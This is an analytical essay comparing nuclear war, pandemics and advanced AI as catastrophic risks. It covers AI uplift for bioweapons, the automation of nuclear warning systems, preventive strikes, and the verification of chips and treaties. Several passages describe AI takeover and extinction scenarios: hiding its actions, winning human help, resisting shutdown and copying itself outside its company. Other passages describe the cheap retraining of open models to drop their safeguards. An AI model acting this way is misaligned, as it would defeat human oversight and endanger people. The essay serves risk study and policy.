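AI may help trained scientists more than beginners, because they can recognise its mistakes and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason other studies have found that AI speeds up experienced researchers. There are far fewer experts than novices, but a lack of expertise has held attackers back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 still failed. A group like that could gain a lot from AI that helps it find out what went wrong.

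AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model's knowledge of biology requires stronger protection. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both began applying such protection to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with basic training make biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

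These declarations are a company's judgements about its own product, based largely on tests that involve no laboratory work. Hong's trial gives a reason to doubt how well such tests predict what beginners can do, but much less reason to doubt their predictions about experts, the attackers Anthropic is now worried about.

A company's safeguards also work only while the company controls the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) examines models that anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can cheaply retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for their own purposes. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that downloadable models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, the world would have about that long to prepare for an unprotected equivalent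 after a closed model reaches a dangerous level of biological capability.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, but fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models and suppliers of synthetic DNA checked their orders and customers.

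Over ten years, these figures imply about a 3% chance of such an outbreak without the AI advance, 14% with it, and 4% with both the advance and the safeguards. So the experts thought these ordinary safeguards could remove most of the added danger. AI had already passed the test by April 2025, though most of the experts had expected the advance to come after 2030.

Hong's trial casts doubt on the predicted jump to 1.5%. Its participants used models about as capable as those the Institute's experts had in mind, yet they gained little. Before the trial, a separate group of experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the other participants. That group overestimated both the success rates and the difference AI would make. If the Institute's experts made the same mistake, AI raises the risk by less than a factor of five. But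 the Institute's forecast covers skilled attackers as well as beginners, and AI might also increase the number of people who try. If twice as many people try and each is 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the risk is 2.8 times as high.

The forecast is also about disasters much smaller than those that threaten civilisation. A global catastrophe would kill about 8,000 times as many people as an outbreak that killed 100,000. Nobody has good evidence on whether AI would raise the risk of both by the same factor or help mostly with attacks whose outbreaks end quickly.

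### Defence against outbreaks

AI can also help defenders, though the slowest parts of their work are often physical. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took almost all of that time. An AI system that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved a few days. To save months, AI would have to help people run trials faster, predict side effects well enough for trials to be shorter, or help get factories ready sooner.

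Earlier detection could help more. If cases double every week, an outbreak spotted four weeks sooner is a sixteenth of the size. AI could look for unusual patterns in hospital records or in the genetic material in sewage, but only where somebody collects the data.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps regardless of where an attacker got the instructions, because even an excellent AI adviser cannot supply the physical material. It does not stop people who already have dangerous samples. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. AI may therefore make pandemics more dangerous for some years, even if it eventually makes them less so.

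### Early warning and launch decisions

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States would run three risks by racing China to superintelligence. It could lose the race, it could provoke a war that turns nuclear, and humanity could lose control of the winning AI. The risk of war comes partly from automation, because armed forces that compete to react faster leave their leaders less time to think in a crisis and may eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

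Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a partly automated system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that fears losing its weapons before anyone can order a launch.

A human decision-maker offers little protection without time and independent information. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. An officer with less time, or with more faith in the system, might have passed the warning on as real.

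Better technology could make such mistakes rarer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack on any day of a severe crisis, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the share would rise to about 50%. That would prevent accidental wars if officers treated alarms as sceptically as before. But they would have good reason to trust the new system more, and if they became more than ten times as likely to launch on a false alarm, accidental war would be more likely than before.

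AI might judge some crises better than people because it does not panic or get tired, but it might also miss things that people understand intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI system programmed to expect rational opponents might have made errors in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also feed the system misleading data. False alarms have happened, but nobody has seen how leaders use AI advice in a nuclear crisis, so the claim that AI would make false alarms more dangerous is based on argument.

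Researchers at RAND, an American security policy institute, are less worried. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, they conclude that the scenarios they studied are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight limits mistakes. These are good reasons to expect most crises to end peacefully, as they have so far. But AI could weaken some of these restraints, especially human oversight, and nuclear war is so destructive that even an unlikely route to it matters.

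### Hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries protect some of their weapons by hiding them on submarines or moving them on trucks. Some analysts worry that AI could find these weapons by combining data from many sensors, or make missile defences good enough to stop the few that survived a first strike. A country that could do both might think it could win a nuclear war.

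An attack on a country's nuclear submarines would need to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is about 35%, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But a small nuclear power is in more danger. Britain usually has one armed submarine on patrol, and the same attacker would have a 90% chance of sinking it. A breakthrough in tracking might also expose a whole fleet at once, in which case having ten submarines would not help much.

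Fear that AI could find nuclear submarines could be dangerous even if it never does. Rendall and colleagues argue that a government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike will be quicker to use them in a crisis. Such fears are hard to settle because governments can't count a rival's AI by satellite as they can its missile silos. Each side may overestimate its own advantage and go to war expecting to win. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's command systems.

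AI could also reduce these dangers by helping inspectors monitor arms agreements or helping countries hide their weapons better. AI makes the nuclear balance less certain, but it is harder to tell which side it would favour.

### Striking first to stop a rival's AI

A government might start a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that superintelligence would lead to one. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack or an air raid on data centres might not stop the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either could be suicidal.

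Suppose a government thinks a strike carries a 20% chance of nuclear war, and considers defeat by a superintelligent rival half as bad as such a war. If the strike were certain to stop the rival's programme, it would be worth the risk only if the government thought the chance of defeat without a strike was above 40%. If the strike had only a 50% chance of stopping the programme, that threshold would rise to about 67%. If the government considered defeat as bad as nuclear war, the threshold for a strike that was certain to work would be 20%.

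No government seems close to these thresholds today. That could change if there were clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In 1962 the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, which arguably changed the balance of power less than superintelligence would.

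A strike becomes tempting when leaders believe that the winner of the AI race will dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although he also calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax. A leader who holds both views has reason to fear a rival's success but not his own. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

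### AI as the attacker

In the scenarios so far, the people using AI start the disaster. RAND asked in a 2025 report whether AI itself could drive humanity extinct. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

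They reached a different answer for each method:

- Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too widely scattered for the blasts to reach everyone. The team expected some to survive the fallout and the nuclear winter too.
- Pathogens could plausibly do it, though with great difficulty. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave some 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could get closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
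- Deliberately overheating the planet could also do it. Carbon dioxide would not, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable, but an AI system would have to arrange their production without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that to do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

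Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND team should have started with an AI system that had already taken control of the world. Such a system would have no need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and it could take centuries to reach survivors on remote islands. The objection is strong if AI can gain that much control, a question the RAND team did not try to settle. The RAND report is more convincing about a single attack by an AI system that people are still resisting.

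RAND's first condition, that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, is also disputed. MIRI, Rendall and colleagues, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could cause a catastrophe while pursuing some other goal. It might also do so without nuclear weapons or pathogens.

The two October papers differ over how much evidence to require. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans, and think the possible harm is so great that governments should act even if the fears are probably unfounded. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each step toward extinction, including why the survivors could not recover. They also consider the gradual loss of control that worried Joy, which involves no single disaster. Their method is better for finding weak points in an extinction scenario, but it is less useful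 to a government that has to decide before evidence for the last steps exists, which is the situation Rendall and colleagues address.

RAND's results are fairly reassuring about nuclear weapons and less so about biology. Eliminating every warhead would save a great many lives in a war but would do little to stop a superintelligence from causing extinction. Better defences against disease would remove one of the few existing ways it might do so, and would be worth having even if AI never posed a threat.

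### Where one remedy makes another danger worse

AI is directly connected to both nuclear war and pandemics, which are only weakly connected to each other. A pandemic could weaken a government's ability to handle a crisis, and a nuclear war would wreck hospitals, but neither makes the other much more likely. Most nuclear policy can therefore stay separate from pandemic policy.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if two disasters merely tend to happen together, adding up the expected deaths from separate studies gives the right total, as long as nobody counts the same deaths twice. The total can be wrong if one danger changes how likely or how deadly the other is and the separate studies don't account for this. Decisions about AI can change other dangers in this way. Releasing a powerful model may change the chance of an engineered pandemic, so the people who decide on the release need advice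 from biologists. Racing for superintelligence may change the chance of nuclear war, so an AI strategy written without nuclear experts would leave out one of its main risks.

The evidence that AI increases the biological danger is better than the evidence that it increases the nuclear one. It includes a laboratory trial, the companies' own tests and a numerical forecast, though all concern the early steps towards a catastrophe. The nuclear case rests mostly on historical analogy and reasoning about incentives. It still deserves attention because a war between great powers could kill very many people, and because a leader's mistaken beliefs about AI could be enough to start one.

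Joint planning matters most when a measure against one danger would increase another.

| Measure | Danger it could reduce | Danger it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up general AI to get better vaccines | Pandemics | Misaligned AI, if safety work falls behind |
| Release powerful models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them | Pandemics, if defenders gain more than attackers | Engineered pandemics, if attackers gain more |
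| Automate early warning | Nuclear war caused by human error | Nuclear war caused by misplaced trust in machines |
| Attack or sabotage a rival's AI project | Misaligned AI | Nuclear war |
| Keep AI research secret to stop theft | Misuse of AI | Nuclear war, because rivals can't tell how far ahead a country is |

Warning governments about superintelligence creates a similar problem. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of their own systems. People who want to frighten leaders into caution therefore need to be careful which danger they stress. A government told that AI could escape its makers has a reason to slow down, but one told that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world has reasons to hurry and to consider a strike.

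Limits on the biology information AI provides also hinder scientists who develop vaccines, because they ask some of the same questions as attackers. Companies can reduce this problem by giving fuller access to researchers whose identity and workplace they have checked. These checks protect against strangers, but not against a trusted scientist who intends harm.

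## Which danger is easiest to reduce?

Choosing between these measures also requires estimating how much each would achieve. It helps to consider a danger's tractability, meaning how much it falls for a given amount of extra effort, and its neglectedness, meaning how little people already spend on it compared with its size. A government could spend heavily on the largest danger and achieve nothing if nobody knew how to reduce it, or if a rival could undo the work.

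### What governments would have to control

| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to control | Plutonium, highly enriched uranium, warheads and missiles | Dangerous pathogens, DNA synthesis and laboratory knowledge | Advanced chips, data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Who holds them | Nine governments have weapons, and more have usable material | Thousands of laboratories and companies, as well as nature | A few chip makers and frontier laboratories, and many owners of chips |
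| Can others copy them? | No | Yes | Weights yes, chips no |
| Who profits | Contractors, and governments that feel safer | Almost nobody from an outbreak, but many from the same tools | Companies, investors, governments and ordinary users |
| Can outsiders see a violation? | Often | Rarely | They can see a large data centre, but not what it is computing |
| Warning before disaster | Crises and false alarms, then minutes | Days or weeks while cases spread | Unknown |

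Nuclear weapons look the easiest to control, because the plants that make their fissile material are large and hard to hide. Dismantling warheads is also a more reliable way to reduce the danger than destroying a virus stock or deleting an AI model's weights, because a laboratory can regrow a virus from one forgotten vial and a thief may have a copy of the weights.

AI depends on both model weights and chips, and chips are much harder to copy. Most of the best chips come from one company in Taiwan, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. This is why several of the proposals Hatz reviews treat chips as AI's counterpart to nuclear material.

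Profit makes AI harder to limit, because a cap could take away revenue that companies have promised to investors. No lobby defends pandemics themselves, though scientists and companies do defend the research and trade that could cause one.

The last row matters because people cooperate less when they don't know where the danger begins. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to prevent an imagined climate disaster. When the players are unsure how much is enough, their contributions collapse, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. Everyone knows that the first nuclear explosion over a city would be a disaster, but nobody knows which AI model would be the first that people could not control.

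### Inspecting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits civilian nuclear material. For each plant, its inspectors add the opening stock to what arrived, then subtract what left and what remains. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for", which could mean theft or only a measurement error. At a plant that handles five tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs. So inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal particles from undeclared work.

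Under this system, inspectors are good at detecting when someone takes material from a declared plant, but worse at finding a secret one. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and many countries have since given them wider access.

Counting weapons is a separate job, which the United States and Russia did themselves. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons, watched each other by satellite and sent inspectors to each other's bases, where the inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

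If one missile in twenty secretly carries too many warheads, inspectors who check ten missiles at random have a 40% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If one in five is overloaded, the chance is 89%. Random checks therefore work best against cheating large enough to change the military balance, which is the kind that matters most.

All of this requires governments to let inspectors in. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Other governments can at least treat a refusal as a warning that something may be wrong, but they still have to decide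 how to respond.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not create an inspectorate. At the time, many governments thought germs made poor weapons, the United States had already given up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections. The Soviet government joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

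Verifying a ban on biological weapons would be difficult even if governments were willing. The equipment that makes vaccines can also grow a weapon, and a country that destroys its stock before inspectors arrive can regrow it from a tiny sample. Suppose there are 10,000 laboratories in the world, and five of them work on weapons. Suppose also that inspectors recognise a weapons laboratory 80% of the time and suspect an innocent one 2% of the time. They would identify four weapons laboratories and suspect about 200 innocent ones, so only about 2% of the laboratories they suspected would be working on weapons.

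Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets and American research on defence against germs. The first objection is serious, but inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. A government planning a large programme would have to hide it from inspectors for years and trust every employee to keep quiet.

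In December 2022 the members created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* lists the group's subjects, which include verification, advances in science and preparedness for an attack. The group has achieved little. In December 2024 members came close to agreeing on two modest steps, a body to review new science and a scheme to help countries with peaceful biology, but they did not reach the necessary consensus and still had not when they met in August 2025. The following month President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. The convention still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

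Screening DNA orders may achieve more than another attempt to inspect every laboratory, because synthetic DNA has far fewer sellers than users. But cheap benchtop machines could weaken this control by letting laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it.

### Checking chips and training runs

Training a frontier model takes so much computation that doing it quickly requires a great many chips. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. A company with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, but one with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. An inspector who knew where all the large groups of chips were could therefore rule out most secret training runs of this size.

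Researchers have proposed several checks, some of which partly exist.

| Check | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Makers and owners report every sale of an advanced chip | American export licences for some countries, but no worldwide register |
| Location check | A chip answers a signal from a trusted computer, and the delay limits how far away it can be | In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading chip designer, said it was building optional tracking software |
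| Search for data centres | Analysts study satellite images and electricity use | This already works for the largest sites |
| Reports of large training runs | Companies tell a regulator when a run passes a set size | European Union law requires this above 10²⁵ operations, based on companies' own figures |
| Audit of a training run | Inspectors repeat parts of the calculation and compare results | Research prototypes |

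The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. The check could show that a chip sold to a customer in Texas is not in Shanghai, but not what the chip is doing.

Inspectors would learn more from an audit, in which the company would save its model at regular points during training and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches from one saved point to the next. If the company had falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches, checking 60 would find at least one false stretch about 95% of the time. This would take only 6% of the computing power that the company claimed to have used. The inspectors would also need access to the model and its training data, which the company would want to protect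 from spies. And they could audit only the runs they knew about, so they would miss any training done in a secret data centre.

Better training methods could also make chip controls less useful. If researchers halved the required number of chips every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years. Chip controls also don't address weights that are already public, or harm from models too small for the controls to cover. Limits on AI are therefore easier to verify than limits on biology while training remains expensive, but no international body yet inspects data centres, and verification gets harder the longer inspections are delayed.

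### The nuclear record

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. By January 2026, 12,187 remained, a drop of 83%. No other effort to reduce the three dangers has achieved a reduction this large.

The reduction in nuclear arsenals began with better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the warheads. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to make later treaties possible, including a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole category of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. The declaration alone was not enough. At Reykjavik in 1986 the two leaders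 discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but they could not agree about Reagan's plan for missile defence. Arsenals fell fastest once the Cold War was ending, when each side had far more warheads than it could use and the Soviet economy was collapsing.

Reductions in nuclear warheads have almost stopped. Based on figures in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*, the total fell by an average of about 1,400 a year over four decades, but by only 54 in 2025. As SIPRI points out, even this decline came only from dismantling retired warheads, which prevents their theft or reuse but does not reduce the number ready for war.

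New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for a time, but Washington did not want to restrain its own arsenal while China's was growing. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that the two countries had no formal or informal limits and were not negotiating new ones. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings remain in force.

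The loss of inspections and data exchanges matters as well as the loss of limits. Outside experts now have to estimate more of what the two governments used to tell each other. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) counts 3,912 deployed warheads worldwide, 100 fewer than SIPRI. That gap is harmless among researchers, but military planners who are unsure how many warheads a rival has tend to assume the worst.

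Adding China makes a new deal harder. Two rivals can both accept equal numbers, but suppose each of three rivals wants at least as many warheads as the other two combined. If the arsenals are a, b and c, the first country needs a ≥ b + c and the second needs b ≥ a + c. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c, so the third country can't have any warheads, and by the same reasoning neither can the others. The three could keep warheads under a deal only if at least one accepted having fewer than the other two combined, perhaps because it trusted them not to join forces or thought a smaller arsenal was enough to deter them.

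No such deal is near. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join talks on cuts. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The sentence helped in 1985 because Reagan and Gorbachev went on to negotiate, which Trump, Xi and Putin have not yet done.

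### The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has a good record on its main purpose, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, although dozens have the industry to make them. Hatz discusses one explanation, that the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from anyone else. Countries without the bomb got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

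That promise is now the treaty's weak point. Its 191 members met for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The United States and Iran argued throughout about Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli attacks on it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences can't ignore such issues but shouldn't focus on them.

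The conference's rules also make failure likely, because any country can block the document. If each of 191 countries had just a 1% chance of blocking it, independently of the others, the chance that none would block it would be 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 15%. Negotiators tried to avoid a veto by removing whatever anyone disliked, but they still didn't reach agreement. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they dropped the direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, along with any expression of concern about North Korea's weapons.

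The treaty and its inspections continue without a final document, so the failed conference did little immediate damage. A greater danger is that more countries will decide the treaty no longer protects them. Every new country with nuclear weapons is another government that could start a nuclear war by mistake, and has another set of weapons that someone could steal.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

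Rivals have worked together against disease before. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, and neither lost anything when the other's people stopped catching the disease. The campaign cost around $300 million in total. It was easier than most health campaigns because the virus had no animal host, its victims had an obvious rash, and the vaccine kept well in hot countries.

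The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the failures of COVID-19, to prepare the world for a disease that nobody has seen yet. No country can sign or ratify it until members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from them, although the headline of KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes it as signed. In May 2026, members extended the negotiations by another year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports.

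Richer countries want laboratories to upload the genetic sequence of a new pathogen immediately, so that scientists anywhere can start work on a vaccine. Poorer countries shared data during COVID-19 and then waited while rich countries bought several doses for each of their citizens, so they want a guarantee that whoever uses their data will share the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Some would put the data in a database open only to users who sign a contract with WHO.

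Poorer countries are right to insist on a promise in advance. Once they have uploaded a sequence, they have nothing left to bargain with, and a government with too few vaccines will probably give them to its own voters first. But arguments over access to a closed database could take weeks while the disease spreads.

Countries have solved this problem for one disease. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it expected that it could not afford vaccines made from them. Four years later WHO members adopted a scheme for pandemic influenza in which companies that use the samples promise vaccines, drugs or other help. A general scheme is harder to negotiate because it must cover unknown diseases, as well as companies and university laboratories that may never make a product.

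The latest talks have moved slowly. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part. A ninth round ended in November without agreement. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that further rounds are planned from January to March. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is unlikely to be one of them.

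In one respect, pandemics are the easiest of the three dangers to reduce, because a country can strengthen its own defences without waiting for others to agree. It can monitor sewage for new viruses, stockpile protective equipment and improve the air in hospitals. These measures help against both natural and engineered diseases, and they save lives in ordinary flu seasons.

### What the world spends

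Nobody publishes comparable totals for all three dangers, and the available figures cover different things.

The United States government spends about $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and securing nuclear material. The IAEA's inspections cost about €150 million a year. Charitable foundations give only tens of millions to nuclear security, and have given less since the MacArthur Foundation, long the largest donor, ended its programme. The nine nuclear powers spent about $100 billion on the weapons themselves in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

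Pandemic preparedness has the largest budget of the three because it includes ordinary public health. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that an adequate worldwide system would cost $31 billion a year, including about $10 billion in additional international funding. Much less goes to preventing deliberate attacks. Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

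The clearest public figure for spending on AI safety is the £66 million a year that Britain has given its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Charities and governments together probably spent between $100 million and $300 million on preventing AI disasters in 2024. AI companies also pay for safety research, but much of it makes their products more useful too, so it's unclear how much to count.

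Mengesha thinks that work on AI risk puts too little effort into responding to failures. AI companies test models and restrict their use, but they have few arrangements for acting together in an emergency. Preparation is another public good that companies have too little reason to pay for, and a company that commits to a response in advance loses freedom it may want later. Mengesha proposes a public register in which laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specific emergencies, such as a model copying itself outside the company. A company could lose a deposit if it did not follow its plan. The register would be much cheaper than inspecting data centres, but it would work only if the listed emergencies resembled the real one.

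Extra money may achieve more where existing spending is low, because the best projects may still lack funds. Suppose every doubling of spending on a danger removes 10% of the remaining risk. If a field already receives S million dollars a year, another $10 million amounts to log₂(1 + 10/S) doublings. That would cut the risk by about 1.4% in a field with $100 million, but by only 0.06% in one with $2.5 billion.

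This method gives different answers depending on which spending we count. If S for nuclear security is the American government's $2.5 billion, another $10 million looks almost useless. But a charity might pay for informal talks between Russian and American experts, which have little in common with guarding uranium. If the relevant field receives $40 million, the same $10 million cuts the risk by about 3.3%, more than fifty times as much as under the larger budget. A field can also have a small budget because nobody has found anything useful to fund, so neglectedness is only a clue that money might do some good.

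### Equal money, different risks

Suppose a donor can give the same amount to either nuclear security, which would cut the nuclear risk by 5% of its current level, or AI safety, which would cut the AI risk by 1% of its current level. The starting estimates come from domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and AI a 3% chance.

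The gain is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the money removes. For nuclear war that is 0.55% × 0.05, or 0.0275 percentage points. For AI it is 3% × 0.01, or 0.03 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is about 2.2 million for nuclear war and 2.4 million for AI.

A ranking by size alone would put AI far ahead, because the experts thought it more than five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The gains are almost equal because the nuclear spending removes five times as large a share of the risk it targets. If it removed 6% instead of 5%, nuclear security would be the better choice. At these odds, nuclear spending is the better choice if it removes more than about 5.5 times the share that AI spending does.

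Superforecasters thought extinction much less likely, but using their estimates hardly changes the comparison. It does change if the donor wants to prevent a global catastrophe rather than extinction. The table uses the same cuts of 5% and 1%.

| Forecasters and event | Nuclear risk | Gain from a 5% cut, in points | AI risk | Gain from a 1% cut, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, extinction | 0.55% | 0.0275 | 3% | 0.03 |
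| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.07% | 0.0035 | 0.38% | 0.0038 |
| Experts, catastrophe | 8% | 0.4 | 12% | 0.12 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 4% | 0.2 | 2.1% | 0.021 |

For preventing catastrophes, nuclear security does more than three times as much good if we use the experts' odds, and nearly ten times as much if we use the superforecasters'. So the choice again depends on whether the donor cares most about extinction or about catastrophes of any kind.

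Spending to prevent engineered pandemics could reduce the risk of extinction more than spending on either of the other two threats. The experts gave engineered pandemics a 1% chance of causing extinction, so removing 3% of that risk would match the gain from reducing AI risk. That may be easily achievable, since the biosecurity experts in the 2025 survey expected safeguards on AI models and DNA orders to cut the yearly chance of a large man-made outbreak from 1.5% to 0.4%. But the superforecasters put the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at only 0.01%. Removing all of it would lower the total risk by just 0.01 percentage points, though that is still more than either of the other two gains by their estimates.

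The 5% and 1% figures are much less well supported than the odds, because nobody has measured how much any project reduces a risk. We can't run the century twice, once with a treaty and once without it. The odds also date from before ChatGPT. For a donor who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI, the same 1% cut would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. But anyone who thinks AI is that dangerous may also think that ordinary safety research would achieve less than a 1% cut.

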